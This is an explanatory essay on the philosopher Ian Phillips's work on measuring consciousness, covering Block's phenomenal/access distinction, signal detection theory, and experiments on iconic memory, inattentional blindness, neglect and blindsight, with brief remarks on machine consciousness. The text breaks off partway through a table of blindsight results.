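# Ian Phillips on the science of consciousness and the question of machine minds

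## Ian Phillips and how awareness is measured

Ian Phillips is a philosopher of perception at Johns Hopkins University who writes about conscious experience and runs experiments on it. Much of his work concerns how others can establish what a person experienced when that person looks at a screen and denies having seen anything. Psychologists rely on what people say and what they can do, and Phillips argues that the field has no agreed way to draw conclusions about experience from either.

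That problem bears on whether a machine could be conscious, because a computer program can both produce sentences about its own states and tell one stimulus from another. Anyone who tests a program for consciousness must decide what such performances show, and the available tests come from work on people. Phillips has written little about this. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no paper devoted to AI consciousness, and his known remarks on AI are brief. Most of what his arguments mean for machines must therefore be inferred.

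Phillips studied physics and philosophy at Oxford from 1999 to 2003 and stayed for a graduate degree in philosophy. He completed a doctorate on experience and time at University College London in 2009. After posts at Oxford, University College London and Birmingham, he moved to Johns Hopkins in 2019, according to his University of Oxford faculty page, *Ian Phillips*. His chair there spans philosophy and the psychological and brain sciences, and he is also a visiting professor at Oxford from 2026 to 2029. In 2021 he shared the Lebowitz Prize, awarded by the academic honour society Phi Beta Kappa, with Ned Block of New York University. The prize goes each year to two philosophers who hold contrasting views on a chosen topic, according to the society's *2021 Lebowitz Prize Awarded to Philosophers Ned Block and Ian Phillips* (2021). Their topic was "Perception, Consciousness and the Self".

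### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction Block (1995) drew in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. He complained that the word "consciousness" was being used for several different things, and he separated two of them. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with seeing, tasting or being in pain. Block doubted that anyone could define this notion without circularity, and thought one could at best point to examples. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, guiding action and report. He gave report the least weight of the three because he wanted to allow for access-conscious states in animals without language, such as chimpanzees.

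In Block's everyday example, you are deep in conversation when you realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. Block says you were phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access conscious of it only at noon.

Phillips would describe such a case differently. Replying to a similar example in Phi Beta Kappa's *2021 Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Perceive Our Selves*, a 2022 podcast, he distinguished information that is available to a person from information the person has used. Experience can include things we don't attend to, but in his view we can still draw on them, and the idea of an experience wholly out of the subject's reach is mistaken. On this view, you had access to the noise of the drill all morning, since you could have complained about it or raised your voice over it, and at noon you only began to attend to it.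 We can't tell from the example which description is right, because your only testimony about the earlier noise dates from noon or later, when you have access to it on either account. Block said in the same conversation that he and Phillips both want experimental evidence here.

Block also described the reverse case, access without experience. He imagined a robot computationally identical to a person but with a silicon brain that supports no phenomenal consciousness. He held that such a robot is conceptually possible, though he conceded that the point is very controversial. This claim about concepts leaves open what any actual silicon system would experience.

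### A proposal to redefine the pair

Thirty years later, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues attacked the distinction in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), blaming it for a long stalemate between two families of theory. According to sensory theories, certain kinds of processing in the brain's sensory areas are enough for experience. According to cognitive theories, experience also requires a further step that makes the content more widely available. In global neuronal workspace theory, which is a cognitive theory, that step is the broadcasting of information across many brain areas.

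Mudrik and colleagues propose that we speak of two necessary conditions for consciousness rather than two types of it. The first is that the content be "potentially phenomenal", meaning that its format can give an experience its distinctive quality. The second is access, meaning that the content is integrated with other systems enough to have at least a minimal influence on thought or behaviour. Processing that meets only one condition counts as unconscious. They draw on the history of colour vision research, in which two theories that had competed for decades turned out to describe successive stages of one process. If consciousness is similar, sensory theories may explain why an experience feels the way it does, and cognitive theories may explain why there is any experience at all.

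They apply the scheme to AI in passing. An AI system might have access to its internal states and still not be conscious, because access without phenomenal content would not be enough. Block's terms also allow this. The two differ over a system that lacks access, which is unconscious under the new definition without further inquiry, while Block's terms leave open whether it is conscious.

In his two-page reply, *In defense of a distinction* (2026), Phillips denies that Block was confused. Talk of types can easily be restated as talk of conditions. One condition is that there is something it is like to be in a state, and another is that the state's content is available. Block then claims that a state can meet the first condition without the second. Mudrik and colleagues accept that the two concepts differ, so Phillips asks where the conceptual confusion lies. They do say that a state that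 cannot influence behaviour in any way remains unconscious, but Block's claim does not require such states. It requires only states whose content is unavailable for reasoning, rational action and report, and these might influence behaviour in other ways.

Phillips adds that the redefined pair duplicates a distinction already in use, between what makes an experience the particular experience it is and what makes it conscious at all. Both distinctions are useful, but giving one the other's name would leave no terms for asking Block's original question. His main objection is to presenting the proposal as a reconciliation, when he considers it "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". The central dispute is whether experience can occur without access. Sensory theorists say that it can, so a definition that requires access makes their opponents right "by conceptual fiat".

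This reply is convincing on the dispute itself. Mudrik and colleagues do cite evidence, including experiments in which parts of the prefrontal cortex still track visual experience when subjects don't have to report anything. But if that evidence shows that experience depends on access, it can be stated in Block's vocabulary too, and the redefinition adds nothing. The objection doesn't undermine their practical advice, which is to test rival accounts of access against one another and do the same for rival accounts of phenomenal content. Researchers can do both without agreeing on a definition.

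Phillips defends a distinction but doubts its best-known application. The letter allows that Block's claim about experience without access may be empirically false, and in the podcast Phillips came close to saying that it is. He objects to settling the question by choice of words.

### Subjective and objective measures

Whichever vocabulary they adopt, researchers need a way to find out whether a person experienced a stimulus. Subjective measures use people's reports of what they experienced or how confident they are. On the widely used Perceptual Awareness Scale, for example, subjects rate how clearly they saw the stimulus and can choose an intermediate answer such as "brief glimpse". Objective measures use how well people detect or discriminate the stimulus, such as whether they can tell a horizontal line from a vertical one.

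The case for subjective measures is that experience belongs to the subject, so researchers should ask the subject about it. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading cognitive theorist, and colleagues argued this in 2006. Phillips questions this inference. A person who answers "the line was horizontal" is talking about the world, but may be expressing a point of view on it just as much as a person who answers "I saw a line". Objective measures also depend less on how a cautious subject understands the word "see", but a correct answer might come from processing that involved no experience.

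The two kinds of measure have given conflicting results since the nineteenth century. In 1898 the psychologist Boris Sidis described people who complained that they could not see dim or distant figures, yet guessed what the figures were at rates well above chance. Sidis inferred a second, hidden self that perceives what the waking self cannot. Later critics, among them Charles Eriksen in 1960, gave a simpler explanation, which Phillips takes up in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). On this view, the subjects had a weak conscious perception, good enough to guide a guess but too poor for them to acknowledge as seeing. The same pattern appears in present-day experiments when a second image masks a briefly shown first one, or when a subject's attention is elsewhere. It also characterizes blindsight, the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex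 to respond to stimuli they deny seeing.

### Signal detection theory

The plainer account rests on signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertainty. Psychologists mainly use it to separate sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell signal from noise, from the response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the observer says "yes". Raw scores mix the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of swear words, for which experimenters had found higher perceptual thresholds than for neutral words. People may perceive swear words less well, which would be a difference in sensitivity. Or they may perceive them equally well but want to be surer before saying one aloud, since a mistake would be embarrassing, which would be a difference in response criterion.

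In the model, every trial produces internal evidence, such as apparent brightness. The amount varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus does not, because attention drifts and nerve cells are noisy. Evidence on blank trials forms one bell curve, and evidence on stimulus trials forms another with a higher mean. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in units of their shared standard deviation. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds the criterion. The hit rate is the share of the stimulus curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the blank curve above it.

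The following figures are invented for illustration. An observer has a d′ of 1, so the blank curve has its mean at 0 and the stimulus curve has its mean at 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The observer is cautious and sets the criterion at 2. In a second task, the observer must say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, and picks the one with more evidence.

| Task | Calculation | Result |
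|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on blank trials | share of the blank curve more than 2 standard deviations above its mean | about 2% |
| "Yes" on stimulus trials | share of the stimulus curve more than 1 standard deviation above its mean | about 16% |
| Correct choice between two intervals | Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) | about 76% |

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The square root of 2 appears because the observer now compares two noisy readings, whose difference has an average of 1 (the value of d′) and a standard deviation of √2. The observer chooses correctly whenever that difference favours the interval with the stimulus.

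Working backwards from the "yes" rates shows that both results come from one observer, though to a casual reader they look like the results of two, one almost blind to the stimulus and one who often perceives it. Sensitivity (d′) equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, once each has been converted to a position on a standard bell curve. The hit rate of 16% corresponds to −1 and the false-alarm rate of 2% to −2, so d′ is −1 − (−2) = 1, the same value that yields 76% in the two-interval task. If the observer relaxed and moved the criterion down to 0.5, the hit rate would rise to 69% and the false-alarm rate to 31%, but d′ and the 76% would not change.

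The model also reproduces the pattern that impressed Sidis. On about 82% of two-interval trials, the evidence in both intervals is below 2, so the cautious observer would deny that either contained anything if asked about each separately. If forced to choose between the intervals on those same trials, the observer would still be right about 73% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal width is often doubtful. It also assumes that the criterion stays fixed. If the criterion varies from trial to trial, sensitivity in a yes/no task looks lower than it is, while a forced choice is little affected. Phillips notes that some experiments have found departures from the √2 rule and that one review of the literature found little reason to accept it. A gap between a real subject's results on the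 two tasks may therefore come from the criterion or from a false assumption, and researchers have to check which.

Even when every assumption holds, we cannot determine from the theory alone on which trials the observer experienced the stimulus. The observer in the example says "no" on 84% of stimulus trials. The observer may have had a faint experience on many of those trials but hesitated to call it seeing. Or the criterion may mark a boundary within perception itself, so that weaker evidence never became experience and the correct guesses drew on unconscious information. Both descriptions fit the same curves and predict the same percentages. A high d′ does not establish experience either, since one can calculate d′ for a smoke alarm.

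Phillips argues this point in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on recommendations by François Stockart and colleagues for better experiments on unconscious processing. He welcomes most of them. Blank trials let researchers separate sensitivity from bias, larger numbers of trials reveal weak sensitivity, and graded scales stop experimenters from lumping a brief glimpse together with no experience. But he expects only modest progress even if every laboratory adopts all the recommendations. Graded reports would still depend on where each subject sets the criterion, and researchers would still disagree about how bias and sensitivity correspond to consciousness.

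The dispute between sensory and cognitive theorists would also remain, because both sides can accept all the behavioural results and disagree only about which of them reflect experience. In *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2018), Phillips treats the underlying problem as a severe obstacle for the field. The evidence that identifies a conscious state is also evidence that the subject has cognitive access to it.

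## Experiments on ordinary observers: can experience be studied apart from report?

### The methodological puzzle

At a conference in 2012, Block bet that within a decade researchers would know whether experience requires cognitive access. Six years later Phillips saw no consensus, and he traced the failure to how any such inquiry has to begin. Researchers start by collecting states they take to be conscious or unconscious, judging by what subjects say and deliberately do. A subject who says "I saw a red square" gives evidence of both an experience and information available for speech. A subject who denies seeing anything, and can do nothing with the stimulus, gives evidence that both were missing. Every case in the starting sample therefore seems to include both experience and access, or neither, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from the sample whether one can occur without the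 other.

The dispute is over what Phillips calls the access hypothesis, which holds that a state is conscious only if its content is directly available to the subject for a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reporting, reasoning and acting. "Directly" means without further processing. Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the workspace theory, distinguish information that can never enter the workspace, information that would enter if the person attended to it, and information that is already there. The access hypothesis counts only the last kind as conscious. Block thinks the second kind may be conscious too. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, a sensory theorist, ties experience to signals circulating within the visual areas, before they engage frontal and parietal regions.

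Michael Cohen and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have argued that experience without access is an unscientific idea, since nothing could confirm or refute it. Phillips disagrees, because a state whose content is unavailable for reasoning and report might still have effects that are evidence of it, such as an emotional reaction. He adds that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm the access hypothesis. He thinks researchers do not yet know how to answer the question, but he does not claim that it is beyond science.

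### Sperling's letters and the two-step reply

The best-known evidence for experience without access comes from a task that George Sperling published in 1960. Subjects see several rows of letters for a fraction of a second. If asked for all the letters, they can name only a few. But if they are cued to report one row after the letters have disappeared, they can name almost all of it, as Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) explain in *More than words*. Subjects cannot know in advance which row will be cued, so they must briefly retain information about nearly every letter. Block concludes that they experience more letters than they can access.

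Phillips replies to arguments of this kind by accepting, for the sake of argument, the experimenters' claims about what information the brain holds, then disputing their assumption about how that information relates to experience. In Sperling's case, he grants that iconic memory, a short-lived store, holds nearly all the letters, and that only a few can pass into a more durable store that supports report. But perhaps subjects experience only the letters that reach the durable store, and the cue affects which letters those are. Subjects would give the same answers whether they experienced only those letters or nearly all of them.

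Rich experience would not by itself refute the access hypothesis. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that while we are looking at something, perception makes much more information available than working memory can hold afterwards. If he is right, a person could experience a great deal and have access to all of it.

### Confidence about cued items

In 2014, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, including Lamme, tried to support the missing assumption with confidence judgements. Their subjects saw a set of rectangles at various angles for a quarter of a second, then a blank screen, then a second set in which one rectangle might have turned. In the conditions designed to tap sensory memory, a cue marked that rectangle during the blank, 50 or 1,000 milliseconds after the first set disappeared. In the working memory condition, the cue came only after the second set appeared. Subjects' answers implied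 that they had retained about ten rectangles when the cue came 1,000 milliseconds into the blank, and just under six in the working memory condition.

Subjects also rated their confidence in each answer. If the additional items had been unconscious, subjects should have been worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when relying on sensory memory. Subjects were about equally good at this in both conditions, so the team concluded that the additional items were part of visual experience.

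Phillips objects that subjects gave confidence ratings only about rectangles the cue had marked. By the team's own account, the cue makes an item robust and available for report. In the main task, subjects can usually detect a change in whichever rectangle the cue marks, but this doesn't show that they could detect changes in most of the rectangles without a cue, and mostly they can't. Likewise, good confidence judgements about the marked rectangle don't establish that subjects could have made such judgements about the others, let alone that they experienced them. Phillips suggests that subjects may never have experienced even the marked rectangle as it was in the first set. An unconscious trace of it might make an unchanged rectangle look familiar in the second set, and a turned one unfamiliar.

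Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) redesigned the test to meet this objection in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*. They showed 101 participants a ring of letters for 250 milliseconds and used no location cue. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds after the letters disappeared, participants said where a particular letter had been and how confident they were. A program added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each error, which kept accuracy near 50% at both delays. Participants reached this accuracy with more letters at the short delay, but their confidence tracked their accuracy better at the long one.

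This is some evidence against rich experience, though it has several weak points. Participants had longer to reflect at the long delay, as Comay and colleagues acknowledge, and at the short delay their confidence still tracked their accuracy better than chance. The question still singles out one letter, though by name instead of by place. And someone who believes that we experience more than we can access can add that this holds for the kind of access on which confidence judgements depend.

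### Evidence for the access hypothesis

Phillips is equally unwilling to accept experiments that seem to favour the access hypothesis, even one that supports an earlier suggestion of his own. He had proposed that the cue in Sperling's task might help determine what subjects experience, even though it comes after the letters. Claire Sergent and colleagues then found what looks like such an effect. They showed subjects a barely visible striped patch and drew attention to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared. Drawing attention to the location made subjects judge the patch more accurately and say less often that they had seen nothing. Sergent's team concluded that late attention can trigger a conscious perception that would not otherwise have occurred.

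The two-step reply applies here too. Perhaps subjects had already experienced the patch, and the cue kept them from losing the experience before they could report it. Sergent's team anticipated this, arguing that if the cue only improved memory for a faint experience, low visibility ratings should rise, but ratings of zero should not become less common. Phillips answers that storage for report may be all or nothing, in which case an experience that wasn't stored would leave the subject with nothing to rate. Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, later found that late cues mainly reduce the number of pure guesses and hardly make the remaining answers more precise. They favour Sergent's interpretation, but all-or-nothing storage would produce the same pattern.

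A newer experiment from Sergent's group is harder to deal with in this way. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) flashed written words for 12 to 48 milliseconds between strings of symbols that masked them, then played a spoken word. When the spoken word was related in meaning, such as "porcupine" after "hedgehog", participants got better at detecting that a written word had appeared and at naming it. They still could not report whether it had been in capitals or where on the screen it had appeared. On the usual account of masking, the symbols disrupt the circulation of signals within the visual areas, and Lamme thinks experience consists in this circulation. He therefore cannot easily say that participants had already experienced the written word and that the spoken word only helped them report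 it. He could still say that the masks sometimes failed, or that participants came to know which word had been there without visually experiencing it.

Experiments on colour have led to a similar impasse. Bronfman and colleagues used coloured letters in a version of Sperling's task and found that people could judge how varied the colours were in rows the cue had not picked. They argued that people must experience the individual colours to do this. Ward and colleagues disagreed. Most of their subjects reported only a general sense of colour in those rows. Subjects also failed to notice when the experimenters shuffled the colours among the letters, keeping the variety the same, which looks like evidence that they never experienced the individual colours. But both sides agree that people do not store the individual colours for later report, and Phillips points out that this alone explains both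 of Ward's findings, because people can't describe or compare colours they have not stored, whether or not they experienced them.

### Experiments without report

To avoid any trouble that reports cause, no-report paradigms track changes in experience through other signs, such as eye movements. Many use binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the person's perception switches between the two every few seconds. Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed one eye a grating that drifted left and the other eye a grating that drifted right. The eyes involuntarily follow whichever motion the person currently sees, so the experimenters could tell when perception switched even if the subject made no report. The method still depends indirectly on reports. As *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023) explains, researchers trust these eye movements because they match the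 directions that subjects report when asked.

Frässle and colleagues scanned subjects' brains while they reported the switches and while they only watched. They also used a "replay" condition, in which an unambiguous image changed to imitate the switches. They subtracted activity during replay from activity during rivalry, then compared the results for reporting and watching. Almost all the frontal activity specific to rivalry vanished when subjects only watched. Since many researchers think cognitive access depends on frontal areas, some took this to show that experience can change without access.

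Phillips replies that the subtraction was designed to answer a different question: what causes perception to switch. Suppose that frontal activity rises by five units whenever a person experiences a change of direction, and that the experience requires this rise. People experience changes during both replay and rivalry, so the rise would be five units in each. Subtracting one from the other would give zero, even though the experience could not occur without the frontal activity.

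Frontal activity might also be necessary for experience without varying with what the person sees. Phillips distinguishes the core neural correlate of an experience, which makes it the particular experience it is, from the total correlate, which is all the brain activity that together suffices for it. Activity in the visual areas might determine whether someone sees leftward or rightward motion, while steady frontal activity is needed for them to see anything at all. Comparing the two directions would not reveal the frontal activity, because it would be the same in both cases.

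Block is also dissatisfied with no-report designs, because people who have nothing to report can still think about what they see, and so can a bored laboratory monkey. He therefore wants an experiment in which experience changes without a change in thought, and he believes that Brascamp and colleagues have carried one out. In their 2015 study, each eye saw a field of jittering dots that changed direction every 300 milliseconds. When the two fields differed in colour, subjects easily noticed when perception switched from one to the other. When the colours matched, switches still occurred, but subjects detected them an eighth as often, a rate no better than chance. The difference in frontal and parietal activity between periods with and without a switch was also much smaller.

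In *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020), Phillips and Morales objected that this design only equalises thought rather than removing it. The dots changed direction several times a second whether or not perception switched, and Brascamp and colleagues had made these changes look like switches. Subjects could therefore have had similar thoughts, and similar frontal activity, throughout. Phillips and Morales believe that any experiment of this type will face the same difficulty. Researchers can match what people think in two conditions only if people cannot tell the conditions apart. Such conditions look the same, so both sides will expect the same frontal activity in them, and finding it cannot count against either side.

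In *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem*, Block replies that such dots give people little to think about. A subject who sees a face return may think "there is the face again", but nothing similar comes to mind for one field of jittering dots rather than another. He also denies that the two fields look the same. The dots move in different directions, so the experiences differ even if the subject does not notice.

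His point about thought is plausible, but it is a conjecture about what subjects were doing in the scanner, which the study did not measure. His other point suggests that a better test would look for prefrontal activity that varies with which field the person currently sees. Finding it when subjects have no reason to think about the difference would support the cognitive theories. Not finding it would be less informative, since frontal activity could still be part of the constant background.

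### Inattentional blindness

Phillips's own experiments concern cases that most researchers classify as unconscious. People absorbed in a task often fail to report an object in plain view, most famously a person in a gorilla suit who walks through a group of basketball players. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Many of them cite it as evidence that awareness requires attention, and neuroscientists use it to record brain activity that occurs without awareness. Both uses assume that people who say they didn't notice the object didn't see it.

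Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, including Phillips, tested that assumption online with about 25,000 people in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). In three of the five experiments, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a coloured line appeared near the edge of the display for 200 milliseconds. In the other two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while an extra shape crossed it for five seconds. Everyone was then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or new, and afterwards had to choose between two answers about the object's location, colour or shape. In three of the experiments, some people were shown no extra object but answered the same questions, which let the team measure response bias.

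| Experiment | People analysed | Denied noticing the object | Sensitivity of those who denied it (d′) | Bias towards "no" (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Line | 374 | 28.6% | location 0.51 | not measured |
| 2. Line, red or blue | 1,261 | 27.7% | colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3. Line, with confidence ratings | 5,296 | 30.9% | location 0.34 (most confident only) | not measured |
| 4. Moving shape | 1,278 | 57.3% | colour 0.82, shape 0.21, location 0.07 | 0.85 |
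| 5. Moving shape, new colours | 10,830 | 29.0% | colour 0.12, shape 0.23, location 0.03 | 0.45 |

The percentages cover only people who were shown the object. All the sensitivity values are reliably above zero except the two for the location of the moving shape. In the first experiment, 63.6% of the people who denied noticing the line picked the correct side, where guessing would give 50%. The high value for colour in the fourth experiment is probably inflated, because people tended to guess the colour they had not been attending to. The fifth experiment used orange and green to avoid this, and the effects there were small.

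Bias (c) is the distance of the response criterion from the midpoint between the signal and noise curves, and a positive value means that people lean towards answering "no". In the fifth experiment, 71% of those shown the object said they had noticed something, compared with 7% of those shown nothing additional. One reviewer, in the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper by Nartker and colleagues, calculated that the bias would have been zero only if 29% of the people shown nothing had claimed to notice something, which is hard to imagine. The team replied that signal detection theory applies to far more than faint stimuli. Even so, a positive value establishes only that people do not say "yes" lightly, and those who said "no" may not have had any experience that they were reluctant to report.

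The reviewer also thought the results left most inattentional blindness intact. In the first experiment, 107 people denied noticing the line, of whom 68 then chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If another 39 were right by luck, only 29 had any real information, and counting them as having noticed would lower the rate of blindness from 28.6% to about 21%. The team rejected this calculation because it sorts people into those who saw the line and those who did not, when seeing may come in degrees. The team couldn't tell from their data which view is right. Anyone who has been asked about one unexpected object will look out for the next, so each person was shown only one, and the team had to pool everyone's answers as if they came from a single observer. The pooled total could be the same whether a few people saw the line well and many missed it or everyone saw it dimly.

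A more telling result comes from the 204 people in the third experiment who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet as a group located the line better than chance. The reviewer suspected that some had misread the confidence scale, because 18 of them were also highly confident about where the line had been. The team replied that the result held without those 18, and that people who had noticed the line showed hardly any sign of misreading the same scale. It is still odd that the 601 people who were only moderately confident of having noticed nothing did no better than chance.

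Two of the three reviewers raised the possibility that the correct answers came from unconscious perception, as many researchers believe happens in blindsight. Nartker and colleagues had written in an early draft that "the inattentionally blind can see after all", and eLife's editors at first judged the evidence incomplete. Nartker's team removed the sentence and now describes its claim about awareness as "tentative and secondary to our primary finding", which is that the sensitivity exists. The team still favours a conscious interpretation, arguing that when people deliberately and correctly judge a feature of an object, we should presume they perceived it consciously unless there is a compelling reason not to.

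A critic can give Phillips's own two-step reply, granting that information about the line survived but denying that anyone experienced it. The finding is still a problem for researchers who use inattentional blindness as an example of perception without awareness. They have treated a "no" as a sign that both experience and access were absent, but some people who said "no" had enough information about the object to answer a direct question about it.

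## Brain-damaged patients and the debate with Ned Block about unconscious perception

Nartker and colleagues could surprise each subject only once, whereas researchers have tested some patients with brain damage for decades. These patients respond correctly to things they deny seeing, and many researchers regard them as the best evidence that people can perceive without consciousness. Phillips doubts that the patients perceive unconsciously, and he has argued at length with Block, who believes in unconscious perception.

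### Two requirements

Phillips and Block both accept that the brain processes some visual information unconsciously. They disagree over whether perception of the same basic kind as ordinary conscious seeing can also occur without experience. Their *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2017) starts from the philosopher Tyler Burge's definition of perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual". A representation is objective if it concerns things in the world rather than the stimulation they cause. Burge takes perceptual constancy as the mark of objectivity, as when a shirt looks the same colour indoors and outdoors although the light reaching the eye has changed. A representation belongs to the individual, rather than just to the visual system, most clearly when the person can use it to guide their actions.

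In a convincing case of unconscious perception, the state must be unconscious, not merely unreported, and it must be perception by the person. Phillips thinks evidence for one of these tends to undermine evidence for the other. To make sure people are not conscious of a stimulus, experimenters weaken it until people cannot use it deliberately, but deliberate use was the main reason for crediting them with perceiving it. If they can still use it, they may have faintly experienced it. In *Unconscious perception reconsidered*, he suggests that whatever is enough for perception by the person may also be enough for consciousness.

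Phillips thinks a 2014 experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge meets only one of the requirements. People named the colour of a patch about 25 milliseconds faster when an earlier patch, which they could not detect, had the same surface colour. The lighting in the display changed between the two, so the patches matched in surface colour but not in the light they sent to the eye. Phillips accepts this as good evidence of objective representation without consciousness. But the undetected patch may just have primed the visual system to process the same colour again, in which case the information was never available to the person.

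Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, argues that believers in unconscious perception bear the burden of proof. Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos had claimed that belief in unconscious perception is the default in both everyday thinking and experimental psychology. Phillips argues largely that his view is simpler. Any account of how people respond in experiments on unconscious perception needs conscious perception and a response criterion, while believers add an unconscious signal that can also guide deliberate choices. This is a reasonable starting point, but his view is only modestly simpler. Phillips already accepts that unconscious representations of colour speed up people's answers, so believers need to add only that people can sometimes draw on such representations when they have to guess.

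### An illusion in neglect

In *Consciousness and Criterion* (2016), Phillips examined two studies that Block had described as dramatic evidence for unconscious seeing. Both involved unilateral neglect, in which people with damage to one side of the brain, typically the right parietal lobe, fail to report or respond to things on the opposite side.

In one study, Vuilleumier and Landis (1998) showed patients four black discs, each missing a wedge, arranged so that most people see a rectangle lying on top of them. When asked to mark the middle of the figure, the patients placed their marks as they would for a real rectangle, not as they would for two separate lines. Since the illusion requires all four discs, the patients' visual systems must have used the two on the neglected left. Vuilleumier and Landis then showed two such figures, one above the other, and asked whether they were the same.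 Patients made almost no errors when the figures matched or differed on the right, but many when they differed on the left. Vuilleumier and Landis concluded that the patients perceived the left-hand discs unconsciously. Block added that conscious and unconscious perception must be of the same kind, since both contributed to a single percept.

Phillips points out that the figures patients compared differed in whether the left-hand discs were solid black or striped. The illusion depends only on the edges of the missing wedges, which were the same in both figures, so a patient could consciously see the edges and miss the stripes. Comparing two figures also takes more attention and working memory than marking the middle of one, and neglect patients have trouble with both. Finally, Burge counts registering edges as a stage before perception, so the visual system might register the left-hand edges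 and complete the rectangle without the patient perceiving those edges.

A better comparison task would remove some of these difficulties, but a patient who dimly notices a difference may still answer "same". Phillips calls this the problem of the criterion and thinks it is especially serious for Block. Block believes that people can experience things they cannot access, so he can hardly treat a patient's failure to report the left-hand discs as proof that the patient did not experience them.

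### Block's preferred evidence

In the debate, Block relies instead on continuous flash suppression, which works in people without brain damage. One eye receives a coloured pattern that changes about ten times a second, while the other receives a still picture. People see only the pattern, often for many seconds. When the method works properly, they do no better than chance at saying which picture was there, almost always give the lowest confidence rating, and are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This is better evidence that they are unaware of the picture than if they simply said they hadn't seen it.

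Block cites a 2006 study by Jiang and colleagues to show that the person perceives the hidden picture. They hid a nude on one side of the display and jumbled pieces of nudes on the other, then briefly showed a striped patch and asked participants which way it tilted. People judge tilt more accurately where they are attending, so the experimenters could use accuracy to tell whether the nude had attracted or repelled attention. They excluded anyone who noticed a difference between the two sides. Male nudes usually repelled the attention of heterosexual men, whereas heterosexual women and gay men tended to respond positively or neutrally to nudes of both sexes. Block argues that because sexual preferences belong to the person, a response that follows those preferences also belongs to the person.

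Phillips replies that people's pupil size also varies with their sexual preferences, and we don't count that as something the person does. Block answers that researchers no longer regard pupil responses as simple reflexes, because attention and imagery affect them, and that he knows of no reflex that directs attention in this way. The study can't settle this because, as Phillips notes, experimenters can't change someone's sexual preferences from trial to trial. They therefore can't test whether the preference itself directs attention or merely accompanies an automatic response.

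Block did concede part of Phillips's criticism of another kind of experiment. In 2011, Mudrik and colleagues found that pictures with something odd in them, such as a basketball game played with a watermelon, overcame the suppression sooner than normal ones. This seemed to require unconscious recognition of the oddity. As a control, the team faded the pictures in without suppression, and people noticed both kinds equally quickly. But Phillips cited work by Stein and colleagues on a similar experiment with faces. In the version without suppression, people could predict when the face would appear, which hid that some faces are easier to detect consciously. Block agreed that such controls were inadequate, though he thought the odd pictures probably escaped the criticism because Mudrik's team had matched the basic visual features of the two kinds.

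In *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception*, Block (2016) argues more generally that conscious perception depends on signals passing back and forth within the brain, and that these signals can fail in many different ways. He cites a list of 24 methods of producing unconscious perception, each of which disrupts the signals differently. This variety is a problem for a sceptic who has a separate objection to each method, but less of one for Phillips, whose two requirements apply to them all. If experimenters generally rely on people's denials, the same mistake could affect all 24 methods.

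### Blindsight and the conservative criterion

Blindsight remains the best-known case. The patient GY lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident at age eight, and says he lost all his vision to the right. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts. DB, the first patient of the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz, had damage on the other side and reported seeing nothing to his left. Yet in their blind fields, DB could tell an X from an O, and GY can judge the direction of some moving stimuli almost perfectly. According to the orthodox view, they do this without any awareness, and theorists with competing accounts of consciousness rely on that view. Lamme takes blindsight to show that experience depends on signals returning to the primary visual cortex, while others infer that it depends on the prefrontal cortex.

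Phillips argues that blindsight is severely altered conscious vision, which patients do not acknowledge because they set a conservative response criterion. In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured the criterion of the patient GY. It was 1.867 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present, and close to zero when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. An observer with a criterion of 1.867 and a d′ of 1 would say "yes" to about 9% of stimuli and 1% of blanks. If half the trials were blank, the observer would be right 54% of the time, but would choose the correct interval 76% of the time. Healthy people also become conservative when they can barely see a stimulus, and Phillips finds GY's combination of sensitivity and criterion extreme but not truly exceptional.

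If he is right, patients should acknowledge more awareness when experimenters word the question differently. In 2001, Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright spot at various places in GY's blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the field when told to press it if he was "aware of something". Weiskrantz reported the same contrast in another patient, EY.

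In 2008, Morten Overgaard and colleagues flashed letters to a patient, GR, who answered "seen" or "not seen" in one experiment and used a four-point scale in another. Brogaard and Gatzia reproduce the results for her damaged visual field in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*.

| Available answers | GR's answer | Trials correct | Trials incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Seen | 6 | 1 |
| Two | Not seen | 12 | 14 |
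| Four | Clear image | 7 | 0 |
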